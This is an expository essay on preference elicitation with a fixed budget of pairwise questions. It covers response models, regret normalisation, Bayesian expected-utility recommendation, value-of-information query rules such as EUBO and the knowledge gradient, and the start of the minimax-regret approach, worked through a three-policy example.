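# Choosing a policy by a limited number of pairwise questions: regret and recommendation rules

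## The problem: T questions, then one recommendation

Preference elicitation is the part of decision theory concerned with finding out what a person values by asking them questions. In one version, a person must choose exactly one policy from a set of candidates but cannot write down the utility function (the numerical valuation of outcomes) they use to judge the policies. A system may ask the person T questions of the form "do you prefer this policy or that one?" and must then recommend a single policy. The recommendation is judged by how much that policy is worth to the person.

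"Policy" here includes rules for allocating donor organs, rules for assigning treatments to patients and trained controllers for hydroelectric dams, since in each case somebody runs one of the candidates and lives with the results. Researchers in economics, marketing, operations research and machine learning have worked on versions of this problem, often under different names, and they disagree about what the system should ask and what it should recommend. Much of this disagreement arises because the problem statement leaves more open than it seems to.

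### Why ask for comparisons

Policies are hard to rank because they trade one objective against another. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a water reservoir whose operators want more electricity, fewer irrigation shortfalls and less risk of flooding. Storing water over the winter helps farmers in summer but makes a flood more likely. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, worked on housing in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people are homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units came free in a year. The agency has to weigh keeping returns to homelessness low against helping people in proportion to their need. The US committee on kidney transplants faces a similar choice. According to *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery*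 (2020), it examines what each allocation policy would lead to, such as the number of recipients in each age group or deaths by gender, and then commits to one.

The committee could calculate the best policy if it could say how many extra miles of organ transport one avoided death is worth, and so on for every pair of objectives, but people find such weights very hard to state. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a seriously ill patient who wants a high chance of a cure and few side effects, and who would have to settle every hypothetical trade-off between the two before seeing a single treatment plan. Weights can also have unexpected effects. In the reservoir case, as Hayes and colleagues point out, doubling the weight on power output need not double the power output, because the relation between weights and outcomes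 may be non-linear. Whoever sets the weights is therefore guessing, and that person is usually an engineer, although the decision belongs to the government that owns the dam.

Comparing two options is much easier. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, contrast "I like this film 0.4 much" with "I prefer film A over B". They add that scores change with a person's mood, whereas comparisons tend to stay the same over time. After talking to officials at the Los Angeles agency, Vayanos and colleagues judged that the officials could feasibly pick one of two policies but would find it very challenging to spell out a full profile of preferences. Pairwise questions are not necessarily the best format, however. When Zintgraf and colleagues had 50 online workers choose among job offers, the workers liked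 ranking a whole list better than answering pairwise questions, though the formats led them to offers of about the same quality.

Every question in this problem shows two whole policies, described by their outcomes. Surveys on organ allocation have commonly asked instead whether patient A should come before patient B. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) object in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that this confuses means with ends, because respondents end up reasoning about the mechanism when they care about how many patients die waiting and how fairly hearts are distributed.

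### The pieces of the problem

The candidate set is $\Pi = \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n\}$. Each policy $\pi$ has a value vector $v(\pi)$ with $d$ numerical entries, one per objective. For a heart allocation policy, the entries might be post-transplant outcomes, deaths on the waiting list, geographic ease and equity, with signs chosen so that larger is better. These numbers normally come from a simulation or a statistical model and contain errors, but it is simplest to treat them as known at first.

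The person has a utility function $u$ that turns a value vector into a single number, so the true utility of a policy is $U(\pi) = u(v(\pi))$. Neither the system nor the person can see $u$. Vayanos and colleagues remark that a person who could see it would simply provide it. Most authors assume that $u$ increases with every objective, and many also assume that it is linear, $u(v) = w \cdot v$, with a weight vector $w$ that states how much each objective counts. The system then has to infer these weights, since nobody could state them.

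A small number of questions is useful only because the policies have value vectors. Each answer is evidence about $u$, which applies to all the candidates. Without value vectors, an answer about two policies would be informative about others only through chains of comparisons. In a traffic-control project that Zintgraf and colleagues ran with the city of Amsterdam, 75 candidate settings differed on 11 objectives. A linear utility function for that problem has ten free weights once the overall scale is set, far fewer than 75 separate utilities.

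At step $t$ the system shows a pair $(a_t, b_t)$ and receives an answer $y_t$, equal to 1 if the person prefers $a_t$ and 0 if they prefer $b_t$. (Some versions allow "indifferent" as well.) The record after $t$ questions is

$$H_t = \big((a_1, b_1, y_1), \dots, (a_t, b_t, y_t)\big).$$

A query rule takes the record so far, $H_{t-1}$, and picks the next pair. Vayanos and colleagues also study rules that fix all the questions in advance, as required for a paper questionnaire or a study in which everyone must see the same questions. A recommendation rule takes the full record $H_T$ and returns one policy, $\hat\pi_T$.

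The system can also ask about policies it could not recommend. Vayanos and colleagues keep separate sets for questions and recommendations, and Zilberstein and colleagues ask about hypothetical outcome profiles that existing allocation policies may not achieve. Zintgraf and colleagues show only achievable options, arguing that unachievable ones might bias the person, raise false hopes and waste questions.

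The objective is to make $U(\hat\pi_T)$, the true utility of the policy recommended after query $T$, as large as possible. Researchers mostly state it the other way round, as a loss. Simple regret is

$$r_T = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} U(\pi) - U(\hat\pi_T),$$

the true utility of the best candidate minus that of the recommended one. No question or answer changes the first term, so for any given person the two statements come to the same thing. The name comes from the literature on multi-armed bandits, problems in which an experimenter repeatedly samples options of unknown quality (the "arms"). Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, used it for situations in which a test phase comes first and the real use comes afterwards. Their example is a cosmetics firm trying out several formulas of a cream before it sells one: what matters to the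 firm is the cream it sells. Simple regret therefore leaves out how good the policies shown during the questioning were, a loss that cumulative regret adds up over all T queries.

Nobody observes simple regret with a real person. In the Amsterdam project, two traffic experts used the system until they were satisfied. They settled on different settings when answering pairwise questions but on the same setting when answering ranking questions. Because their true utilities were unknown, nobody could measure how far any of these choices fell short. Zintgraf and colleagues could measure utility only where they had written the utility function themselves, which they did for simulated users and for paid participants who answered in the role of a described character. The same caution applies to regret figures elsewhere in the literature, because someone must supply $U$ before regret can be computed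 from it.

### Where the candidates come from

The candidate set usually comes from an earlier planning or learning phase. Zintgraf et al. and Rădulescu et al. both place the task in the "decision support scenario", which has two phases before a policy is carried out. The planning or learning phase produces a coverage set, which contains at least one optimal policy for every utility function the person might have. In the selection phase, the person picks one policy from that set, with or without help. The T questions are part of this selection phase. Research on multi-objective planning has concentrated on producing the coverage set.

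If $u$ rises with every objective, the system can discard some policies without asking any questions. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so nobody with such a utility function would do better with the dominated policy. The undominated policies form the Pareto front. In Amsterdam, the team simulated 256 traffic-light settings over two hours of rush hour, with ten runs each, and removing the dominated ones left the 75 candidates mentioned above. If $u$ is also linear, the system needs only a smaller set called the convex coverage set, which keeps a best policy for each possible set of weights.

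Zilberstein and colleagues reverse the order by learning the utility function first and then searching for a policy that maximises it, so no list of candidates exists while the person is answering. This suits cases where the feasible policies will change with donor supply or clinical practice. It is also more demanding, because the learned function has to be accurate enough to rank policies that nobody has designed yet.

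### What an answer says about utility

To learn anything from the record, the system needs a response model, an assumption linking true utilities to answers. Three are in common use.

The simplest is that the person makes no mistakes:

$$y_t = 1 \iff U(a_t) > U(b_t).$$

The first assumption in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) is that there is one true utility function and no error in either the person's response or the recording of it. Each answer then permanently eliminates every utility function that disagrees with it. The utility functions that agree with all the answers so far form the consistent set. For linear utilities, the answer "a over b" means $w \cdot (v(a) - v(b)) > 0$, so it divides the space of possible weights with a plane and eliminates the weights on one side.

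The logistic model, usually known by the names of Bradley and Terry, makes the answer a matter of probability. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) writes it in the standard way:

$$P(y_t = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(a_t) - U(b_t))}}.$$

When the two policies are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better policy a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%, so mistakes are concentrated near ties, which seems about right for people. *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage* (2018) describes one way to derive this formula, which is to assume that the person's valuation of each option varies randomly at the moment of choice and that they pick the option they value more at that moment. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the result is the logistic formula.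 If it is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is the similar probit model, in which the probability of choosing $a_t$ is $\Phi\big((U(a_t) - U(b_t)) / \sqrt{2}\sigma\big)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) uses the probit model to tune controllers under a total budget of T comparisons.

Under either of these models, an answer makes some utility functions more plausible than others but eliminates none. Each answer is also an independent draw, so repeating a question gives new information, which it would not do under the error-free model.

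The third model allows mistakes and attaches no probability to them. Answers are correct up to a margin $\delta$:

$$\text{"a over b"} \;\Rightarrow\; U(a) - U(b) \ge -\delta.$$

If the gap between two policies exceeds $\delta$, the person answers correctly. Within that margin they may give any answer, and may give the same wrong one every time, so repeating the question does not help. Zilberstein and colleagues use this model to analyze noisy answers. Vayanos and colleagues use a related one, in which each answer has its own error and the errors total at most a fixed amount over the interview, so a large error on one question leaves less room for errors on the others. The consistent set can still be defined by moving each cut back by the size of the permitted error. A generous margin makes it unlikely that the true utility function is excluded, but each answer then removes less of the set.

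### What a regret of 2 means

Adding 100 to the utility of every policy changes no answer under any of the three models, because they all depend only on differences in utility. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) states that, in the logistic case, two utility vectors that differ by a constant give identical probabilities for every comparison, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The usual remedy is to adopt a convention, such as requiring the utilities to sum to zero.

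If a person has linear utilities and answers without error, the weights $w$ and $\lambda w$ order all outcomes alike for any positive $\lambda$, as Zilberstein and colleagues note, so the answers can't determine the scale. Under the logistic formula above, scale does affect the answer probabilities. Multiplying every utility by ten turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 10, and the person almost never errs. But we can learn from noisy answers only how large a gap is relative to the person's own noise, which the formula uses as its unit. The formula therefore gives a more consistent person larger utilities than a less consistent one who wants exactly the same things.

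Adding a constant to every utility leaves regret unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, but rescaling utility also rescales regret. A simple regret of 2 becomes 20 if utility is measured in units a tenth the size, so a regret figure cannot be interpreted without knowing how utility was normalised. Vayanos and colleagues list three normalisations from the literature: let each weight lie between −1 and 1, make the weights non-negative with a sum of one, or give some benchmark policy a utility of exactly 1. Another option is to report a ratio, regret divided by the utility of the best candidate. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) reports regret ratios, with values below 0.045 for its own method as the number of options grows. Such a ratio does not depend on the scale, but adding 100 to every utility shrinks it, so it is only meaningful if utility has a meaningful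 zero.

Pairwise answers also don't determine the scale of one utility function relative to another. This matters when the system is still unsure between two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and has to compare the loss it would cause under each. Multiplying $u_2$ alone by ten makes every loss under $u_2$ ten times as large but changes none of the error-free answers that $u_2$ predicts, so no pairwise question can show which scale is right. Conventions such as "weights sum to one" are a reasonable way to fix the scale, but they don't come from the answers.

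### Regret on average, at worst, or not at all

After T questions, several utility functions will normally still fit the answers reasonably well, and a policy has a different simple regret under each. To minimise simple regret, a system therefore needs a rule for handling the remaining functions, and there are three usual ones.

The system can hold beliefs, a probability for each possible utility function, which it updates after every answer by means of the response model. It then averages. The expected regret of a policy is

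$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\pi' \in \Pi} u(v(\pi')) - u(v(\pi)) \,\Big|\, H_T\Big].$$

*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, uses the term "Bayesian regret" for this kind of average over prior uncertainty.

Or it can decline to assign probabilities and look at the worst case over the consistent set $C_T$. The maximum regret of a policy is

$$\max_{u \in C_T} \; \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \big[u(v(\pi')) - u(v(\pi))\big].$$

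*RIGA* (2023), a paper on an interactive search method, defines minimax regret in three steps. It takes the worst loss of one option against a particular rival, then the worst loss against any rival, and then finds the option for which that second loss is smallest. If this smallest value is zero, the recommended policy is optimal for the person, whichever utility function in the set is theirs. Vayanos and colleagues also consider a criterion that picks the policy with the highest worst-case utility, without comparing it to the best alternative. In their experiments, switching from this criterion to maximum regret changed which questions were best to ask. So although the query rule and the recommendation rule are defined separately, choosing good questions requires knowing which recommendation rule will use the answers.

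The remaining option is to ignore the size of the loss and consider only whether the recommendation is wrong. The misidentification probability is the chance that the recommended policy is not the best one, $P\big(U(\hat\pi_T) < \max_{\pi} U(\pi)\big)$. Bubeck and colleagues objected that this measure treats recommending a slightly worse policy the same as recommending a disastrous one. But it has the advantage of depending only on which policy is best under each utility function, so it avoids the problems with scale described above.

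Papers also differ in what they take the probability or average over, so two papers can both report an "expected simple regret" and have averaged over different things. The expression for expected regret above takes the answers as given and averages over the people who might have given them. *Open Problem* (Qin, 2023), like most of the bandit literature, holds the truth fixed and takes the probability over the noise in the observations. If the answers are error-free and the rule is deterministic, this second kind of probability can only be 0 or 1.

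### A fixed budget or a fixed level of confidence

The system is given T, which makes this the fixed-budget setting. In the fixed-confidence setting, we instead choose an acceptable probability of error in advance, say 5%, and the system keeps asking questions until it can meet that level. This requires a third rule, the stopping rule, and a good system asks few questions on average. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) defines both settings for ordinary bandits. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) gives guarantees in both settings for noisy pairwise comparisons.

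Qin reports that results for one problem do not generally carry over to the other, although the two look like mirror images. For fixed confidence, theorists had found exactly how many samples the best methods need as the permitted error shrinks. For a fixed budget, two natural guesses at a matching formula had turned out false, and when Qin wrote, nobody knew whether any adaptive method does at least as well as sampling everything equally on every instance.

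A fixed budget suits human respondents because their patience is limited. Vayanos and colleagues say about ten questions is typical for surveys of this type. Participants in the heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues answered roughly 40 each, and the Amsterdam experts answered 22 and 20 pairwise questions before they said they were satisfied. As the Amsterdam interviews suggest, a real interview may end whenever the person chooses. Bubeck and colleagues allow for this by having a recommendation ready after every round. The number of questions people will answer may differ from the number needed for a good recommendation, which depends on the response model and on how close the candidates are to one another.

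### Three policies, three possible utility functions

A small example illustrates the competing rules. The system must choose among three policies, A, B and C, and has narrowed the person's utility function to three possibilities, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entries are the utilities of each policy under each function, and all three functions share a common scale.

| Policy | $u_1$ (probability 0.5) | $u_2$ (probability 0.4) | $u_3$ (probability 0.1) |
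|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Each policy is best under some utility function, so a coverage set would have to keep all three. If $u_1$ is the person's true utility function and the system recommends C, the simple regret is 10 − 5 = 5. If the system still had a question left, it could ask the person to compare A with B. Assuming the person answers without error, "B" would leave only $u_2$, while "A" would leave $u_1$ and $u_3$, with probabilities 5/6 and 1/6.

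Suppose, however, that the budget has run out and the system must recommend one policy using only the table. Reasonable recommendation rules will give different results here, even though they all use the same numbers.

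## Recommending the policy with the highest expected utility

On the Bayesian view, the system should recommend B. It averages each policy's utility over the three functions, counting each function in proportion to its probability. Policy A gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.2, B gets 7.2 and C gets 5.1. The recommendation rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected utility given the whole record of answers:

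$$\hat\pi_T = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_u\big[u(v(\pi)) \,\big|\, H_T\big].$$

Given the system's beliefs, recommending B minimizes its expected loss, even though there is a 60% chance that the person likes A better. The system can also use these beliefs to choose questions.

### How answers change the probabilities

The system's beliefs before the first answer are its prior. After each answer it multiplies the probability of each function by the chance that a person with that function would have answered in this way, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule:

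$$P(u \mid H_t) = \frac{P(y_t \mid u)\, P(u \mid H_{t-1})}{\sum_{u'} P(y_t \mid u')\, P(u' \mid H_{t-1})}.$$

The response model supplies the term $P(y_t \mid u)$. Suppose the system asks about A and B and the person says "B". If people never make mistakes, only $u_2$ remains possible. Under the logistic model, a person with $u_1$ prefers A by 2 units but would still say "B" about 12% of the time, so the probabilities become 13% for $u_1$, 87% for $u_2$ and 0.4% for $u_3$. Later answers can correct these probabilities if the person answered "B" by mistake.

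If utilities are linear in the objectives, the calculation becomes very simple. The expected utility of a policy is then $\mathbb{E}[w] \cdot v(\pi)$, so the system needs only the average weight vector and can ignore how the beliefs spread around it when it makes the final recommendation. (It can't ignore the spread when it chooses questions.)

### Why this minimises expected regret

The proof is short. The expected regret of recommending $\pi$ is the difference between two averages:

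$$\mathbb{E}_u\Big[\max_{\pi'} u(v(\pi'))\Big] - \mathbb{E}_u\big[u(v(\pi))\big].$$

The first term is the average utility the person would get if the system knew their utility function. It is the same whichever policy the system recommends, so the policy with the largest second term has the smallest expected regret. In the example, the first term is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.8, so the expected regrets are 1.6 for B, 2.6 for A and 3.7 for C.

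The proof does not depend on linear utility, the number of candidates or how the person makes mistakes. It does depend on the size of the losses, which two alternative rules ignore. One recommends the policy that is most probably the best, and the other recommends the best policy under the single most probable utility function. Both choose A here, since $u_1$ has a probability of 0.5 and A is best under it. They can disagree in other cases, for example when the same policy is best under two less probable functions. A is more likely than B to be the best policy, but there is a 40% chance that choosing it loses the person 6 units. B's most likely loss is 2 units. A is the right recommendation if the person gains nothing from a policy that is only close to the best, but few choices of policy are like that.

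The averages also depend on the common scale, which we can't determine from the answers. If we multiply every entry under $u_1$ by three, A's average rises to 16.2 and B's to only 15.2, so the recommendation changes. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, acknowledges in a footnote that averaging over utility functions requires calibrating them in some such way, and suggests that readers uneasy about this think of utility as expected money. He assigns the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1 for everyone.

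### What one question is worth

A question is useful to the extent that its answer leads to a better recommendation. Its expected value of information is the expected utility of the policy the system would recommend after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of what it would recommend now:

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(a,b) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid H_t)\, \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi) \mid H_t, y\big] \;-\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\big[U(\pi) \mid H_t\big].$$

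The first question to evaluate is A against B, assuming error-free answers. With probability 0.6 the person says "A", which leaves only $u_1$ and $u_3$ possible and gives A an expected utility of 9. With probability 0.4 they say "B", and B then has an expected utility of 8. The average is 8.6, and the system can get 7.2 without asking, so asking the question raises expected utility by 1.4.

Comparing A with C is worth 1.0. Half the time the person says "A" and gets a policy worth 10. Otherwise they say "C", but the system should still recommend B. After that answer, $u_2$ is four times as probable as $u_3$, so B has an expected utility of 6.4 and C has 5.2. Comparing B with C is worth only 0.6, because nine times out of ten the person says "B", which the system would have recommended anyway.

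Perfect knowledge of the person's utility function would raise expected utility from 7.2 to 8.8, so no series of questions could be worth more than 1.6, the expected regret of recommending B immediately. Comparing A with B provides most of that value, although mistaken answers reduce the comparison's value to about 1.27 under the logistic model. Information gain, by contrast, includes any reduction in uncertainty, even one that could not affect the recommendation.

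### Planning all T questions

Strictly speaking, the value of a question also depends on which questions come after it. Write $V_0$ for the expected utility of the best recommendation with no questions left. With $k$ questions left, the value of holding beliefs $P$ is

$$V_k(P) = \max_{(a,b)} \sum_{y} P(y)\, V_{k-1}(P_y),$$

where $P_y$ stands for the beliefs after answer $y$. The recursion is easy to write down and hopeless to compute directly. The 75 traffic-light settings in the Amsterdam project make 2,775 pairs, each with two possible answers. A plan for ten questions would have to consider more than $10^{37}$ sequences.

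Boutilier treated elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the decision-maker can't see the true state and learns about it through observations. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays fixed. At each step, the program either asks a question or stops and recommends a decision. Each question carries a penalty, but the number of questions isn't fixed. Standard POMDP solvers don't work here because there is a continuum of possible utility functions, so he approximated the value of each belief with a quadratic function fitted in advance. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of this fitting took over three hours, after which the program could choose a question in a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was loose enough that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked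 nonsensical questions.

Most researchers therefore use a one-step (or "myopic") rule, under which the system asks the question that would be best if it were the last. Boutilier gave an example in which this rule fails. Six outcomes form a ring, and the person likes two neighbouring ones very much (utility above 0.9) and the other four very little (below 0.1), but the system does not know which two. Six of the seven possible decisions are gambles, each with even chances of two neighbouring outcomes. The seventh guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75. Each question is about one outcome. Even the most helpful answer leaves two possible pairs, and the best gamble is then worth about 0.725, less than the safe option. No single answer would change the recommendation, so a system using the one-step rule asks nothing and recommends the safe decision. With two or more well-chosen questions, it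 would find a gamble worth about 0.95.

This deadlock can't occur when questions compare whole policies and the answers are error-free, because the system can always compare its current recommendation with a policy that might be better, and switch if the person prefers it. In Boutilier's ring, comparing any one gamble with the safe decision has a one-step value of about 0.03. One-step rules can still waste questions. Given three questions, the rule compares three of the gambles with the safe decision in turn, for an expected utility of 0.85. A better plan starts by comparing two gambles on opposite sides of the ring. This question has no one-step value, but it halves the possibilities, and two more questions then always identify the right gamble, for an expected utility of 0.95. If answers are noisy enough, a single answer may never change the recommendation, so the deadlock can return.

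### The best pair to ask about is the best pair to offer

Even the one-step rule takes a lot of computation, because the system has to work out a new best recommendation for every possible answer to every possible question. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) provides a shortcut. Suppose the system could end the interview by offering two policies and letting the person take the better one. The best pair to offer is also a best pair to ask about.

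For two policies and error-free answers, the best question and the best menu have equal value. Whatever the system asks, it will recommend a policy after each of the two possible answers, and the two policies may be the same. If the person instead chooses from a menu of those two policies, they will pick the better one under their own utility function, so they do at least as well as with the system's recommendation. Every question therefore has a menu worth at least as much. Conversely, the system can show the best menu as a question and recommend whichever policy the person picks, which gives the question at least the value of the menu. The best menu is therefore also a best question.

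| Pair | Expected utility after asking | Expected utility as a menu |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| A, C | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| B, C | 7.8 | 7.8 |

This holds in the running example, where the menu of A and B is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.6, which is also the utility the system expects after asking about them. However, the equivalence holds only for the best pair. A and C make the worst menu but the second-best question, because after the answer "C" the system can recommend B, which wasn't on the menu.

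The first half of the argument applies to any question with two possible answers, including one about hypothetical outcomes. So if only one question remains and the person compares real candidates without error, no such question can beat asking them to compare the best pair of real candidates. This gives some support to systems that show people only achievable options.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, set out how far the result survives mistakes. If the person picks each inferior option with a small constant probability, it still holds, with the technicality that the best set may contain fewer options than the system was allowed to show. Under the logistic model the best error-free menu is only a near-optimal question, and they prove a bound on the loss. For two policies, the bound is easy to derive. If the utilities differ by $g$, the person picks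 the worse policy with probability $1/(1+e^{g})$ and loses $g$ by doing so, an expected loss of

$$\frac{g}{1+e^{g}},$$

which is never more than about 0.28, its value when $g$ is about 1.28. Wide gaps rarely produce mistakes, and mistakes over narrow gaps cost little. In the example, the menu of A and B loses 0.13. Viappiani and Boutilier call the bound surprisingly small in practice, but the logistic formula measures utility relative to the person's own noise. If somebody answers so erratically that all the candidates lie within one unit of each other, 0.28 is a large loss.

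The theorem also leads to a fast search method called query iteration. It starts with any pair of policies, works out which policy the system would recommend after each answer, replaces the pair with those two recommendations, and repeats until the pair stops changing. From A and C, one step leads to A and B. But a search that starts from B and C stays there, because B is the best recommendation after the answer "B" and C is the best after the answer "C", so the result depends on the starting pair. With 506 options, computing the best question exactly took two weeks and computing the best menu exactly took two days, while query iteration took 0.05 seconds.

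### From prenatal tests to Gaussian processes

The approach of treating a person's utility as a random variable and asking the question with the highest expected value of information goes back to *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000). The paper applied it to prenatal testing, where a woman must weigh information about chromosomal abnormalities against the risk that the test causes a miscarriage. Doctors commonly recommended testing to all women over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about each of these outcomes. The decision model had 108 outcomes, and the questions were standard gambles, which ask whether someone would prefer a given outcome for certain or a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Although these questions didn't compare policies, the method still recommended the policy with the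 highest expected utility.

Chajewska and colleagues used utility functions collected from 51 pregnant women for an earlier study. They estimated a prior from four fifths of the women and tested the method on the rest. The system stopped asking questions once its expected loss fell below a threshold. With a loose threshold, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold required an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions and reduced the average loss to 0.015 or less. These average losses are very good for so few questions, but the worst single loss with the loose threshold was 0.28, which would matter a good deal to that woman.

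Later researchers wanted to search among policies that nobody had listed, such as all possible settings of a controller. They commonly use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, usually chosen so that similar settings are likely to have similar utilities. An answer about two settings then also helps estimate the utilities of similar settings, and the method doesn't require utility to be linear in a list of objectives. González, Dai and colleagues (2017) named this approach in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, but they recommended the setting with the highest average chance of winning a comparison rather than the highest expected utility. They also tried a one-step rule for choosing questions, based on the expected improvement in this score, and found that it was slow to compute and chose too many questions about settings that already looked good.

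Fauvel and Chalk (2021) point out in *Efficient exploration in binary and preferential Bayesian optimization* that, with Gaussian beliefs, the policy with the highest expected utility has at least a 50% chance of beating any given rival. This isn't true of beliefs in general. In the three-policy example, B has the highest expected utility but loses to A with probability 0.6. So a Gaussian model hides a disagreement between recommendation rules that would appear with lopsided beliefs.

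The query rules in this literature eventually arrived at the two-item menu as well. In 2022 Lin and colleagues proposed choosing the pair with the highest "expected utility of the best option" (EUBO),

$$\mathrm{EUBO}(a,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{U(a), U(b)\} \mid H_t\big],$$

which is simply the value of the menu. Astudillo and colleagues extended it in 2023 to questions that show $q$ options at once, under the name qEUBO. Menn and colleagues report that both rules do better than Thompson sampling, which draws a utility function at random from the current beliefs and treats it as true, but that all such rules become inefficient when there are many settings to tune, because they search the whole space.

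EUBO ignores the possibility of a mistaken answer. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, showed how to take it into account exactly. "Knowledge gradient" is the name in Bayesian optimisation for the expected value of information of one more observation. The difficulty was that beliefs stop being Gaussian after a pairwise answer, and researchers had assumed that the new averages were intractable. Wu and Gardner noticed that, under the probit model, hearing "a over b" is the same as learning that $U(a) - U(b)$ plus some Gaussian noise is positive. If the noise has variance 1 and $\mu(\pi)$ is the current expected utility of $\pi$, its expected utility after the answer is

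$$\mu(\pi) + \frac{\phi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Cov}[U(\pi),\, U(a)-U(b)]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[U(a)-U(b)] + 1}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[U(a)-U(b)] + 1}},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The answer raises the estimate for every policy whose utility tends to be high when $a$ is better than $b$, and it does so by more when the answer was a surprise. The system finds the best policy after each of the two answers, weights the two by the probabilities of the answers, and has the value of the question. Only the look-ahead is exact, since the Gaussian beliefs that go into it are already an approximation.

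They tested the rule on six standard mathematical functions with two to seven settings, averaging over 20 runs. They always recommended the point with the highest expected utility and scored it by its simple regret. When simulated answers about the best 1% of options were wrong 10% of the time, the knowledge gradient beat random questions, EUBO and a method designed for direct numerical measurements on five of the six functions. It remained competitive when the error rate rose to 30%. So did the method designed for numerical measurements, which makes me doubt that careful modelling of pairwise answers explains most of the performance. Each run used more than 100 comparisons, roughly ten times as many as a survey respondent will usually tolerate.

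In one case study, on a two-dimensional function with error-free answers, EUBO had a regret of 0.0182 after 50 questions, against 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient. EUBO selected pairs very close to the estimated optimum. The knowledge gradient avoided such pairs because its formula assumed noisy answers, and selected pairs spread around the optimum instead. The difference in regret is tiny, but its cause could matter elsewhere, since the "exact" rule is exact only for the amount of noise it assumes. Wu and Gardner also describe EUBO as a lower bound on the knowledge gradient when answers are noisy, which can't be right in general. In the running example, logistic noise reduces the value of asking about A and B to 8.47, while EUBO, the expected utility of the better of the two, is still 8.6.

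### Where the prior comes from

The standard objection to this rule is that somebody has to invent the prior. The objection looks strong in the running example, because the case for B depends entirely on the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the system gave the three utility functions equal probabilities, all three policies would have the same expected utility, 16/3. Equal probabilities aren't a neutral fallback either. If we split $u_2$ into two almost identical functions and gave all four functions equal probability, B would again have the highest expected utility.

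Chajewska and colleagues would reply that the prior can come from data. Medical centres already collect people's utility functions to assess the costs and benefits of treatments, and a new patient probably resembles earlier ones to some extent. But 51 women were too few to estimate how utilities for different outcomes depend on one another, so the researchers treated them as independent in their experiments, an assumption they call too strong in many cases.

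The prior also doesn't have to be exact. If $u_3$ keeps its probability of 0.1, B remains the best recommendation as long as the probability of $u_1$ is below 0.625. The person's answers make the recommendation depend even less on the prior. After one error-free comparison of A with B, a system that started from equal probabilities would make the same recommendation as one that started from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, whichever answer the person gave. Ten questions about 11 objectives won't always remove this dependence, and when the system can ask only a few questions, the prior may well determine which of the remaining plausible policies it recommends.

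I find the reply from data convincing for decisions that many similar people face, as in prenatal testing. But there is no such population for a government choosing how to run a dam or a committee choosing a national rule for allocating kidneys. When information about the distribution of utility functions is hard to get, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, point to minimax regret, which requires only the set of utility functions that are still possible.

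## Recommending the policy with the smallest worst-case regret

The minimax-regret rule recommends the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. The case for it is strongest in public decisions where nobody can defend a prior. An agency that adopts a rule for allocating housing has to justify it to people who didn't get any, and it can hardly do so by citing probabilities that an analyst made up. But it can defend a guarantee that the recommended policy falls short of the best one by no more than a stated amount, under any utility function that agrees with the agency's answers. A guarantee also covers each person separately, whereas a low average can hide a large loss like the one in the prenatal-testing study.

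In the three-policy example, the rule needs only the regret of each policy under each function that is still possible.

| Policy | Regret under $u_1$ | Regret under $u_2$ | Regret under $u_3$ | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
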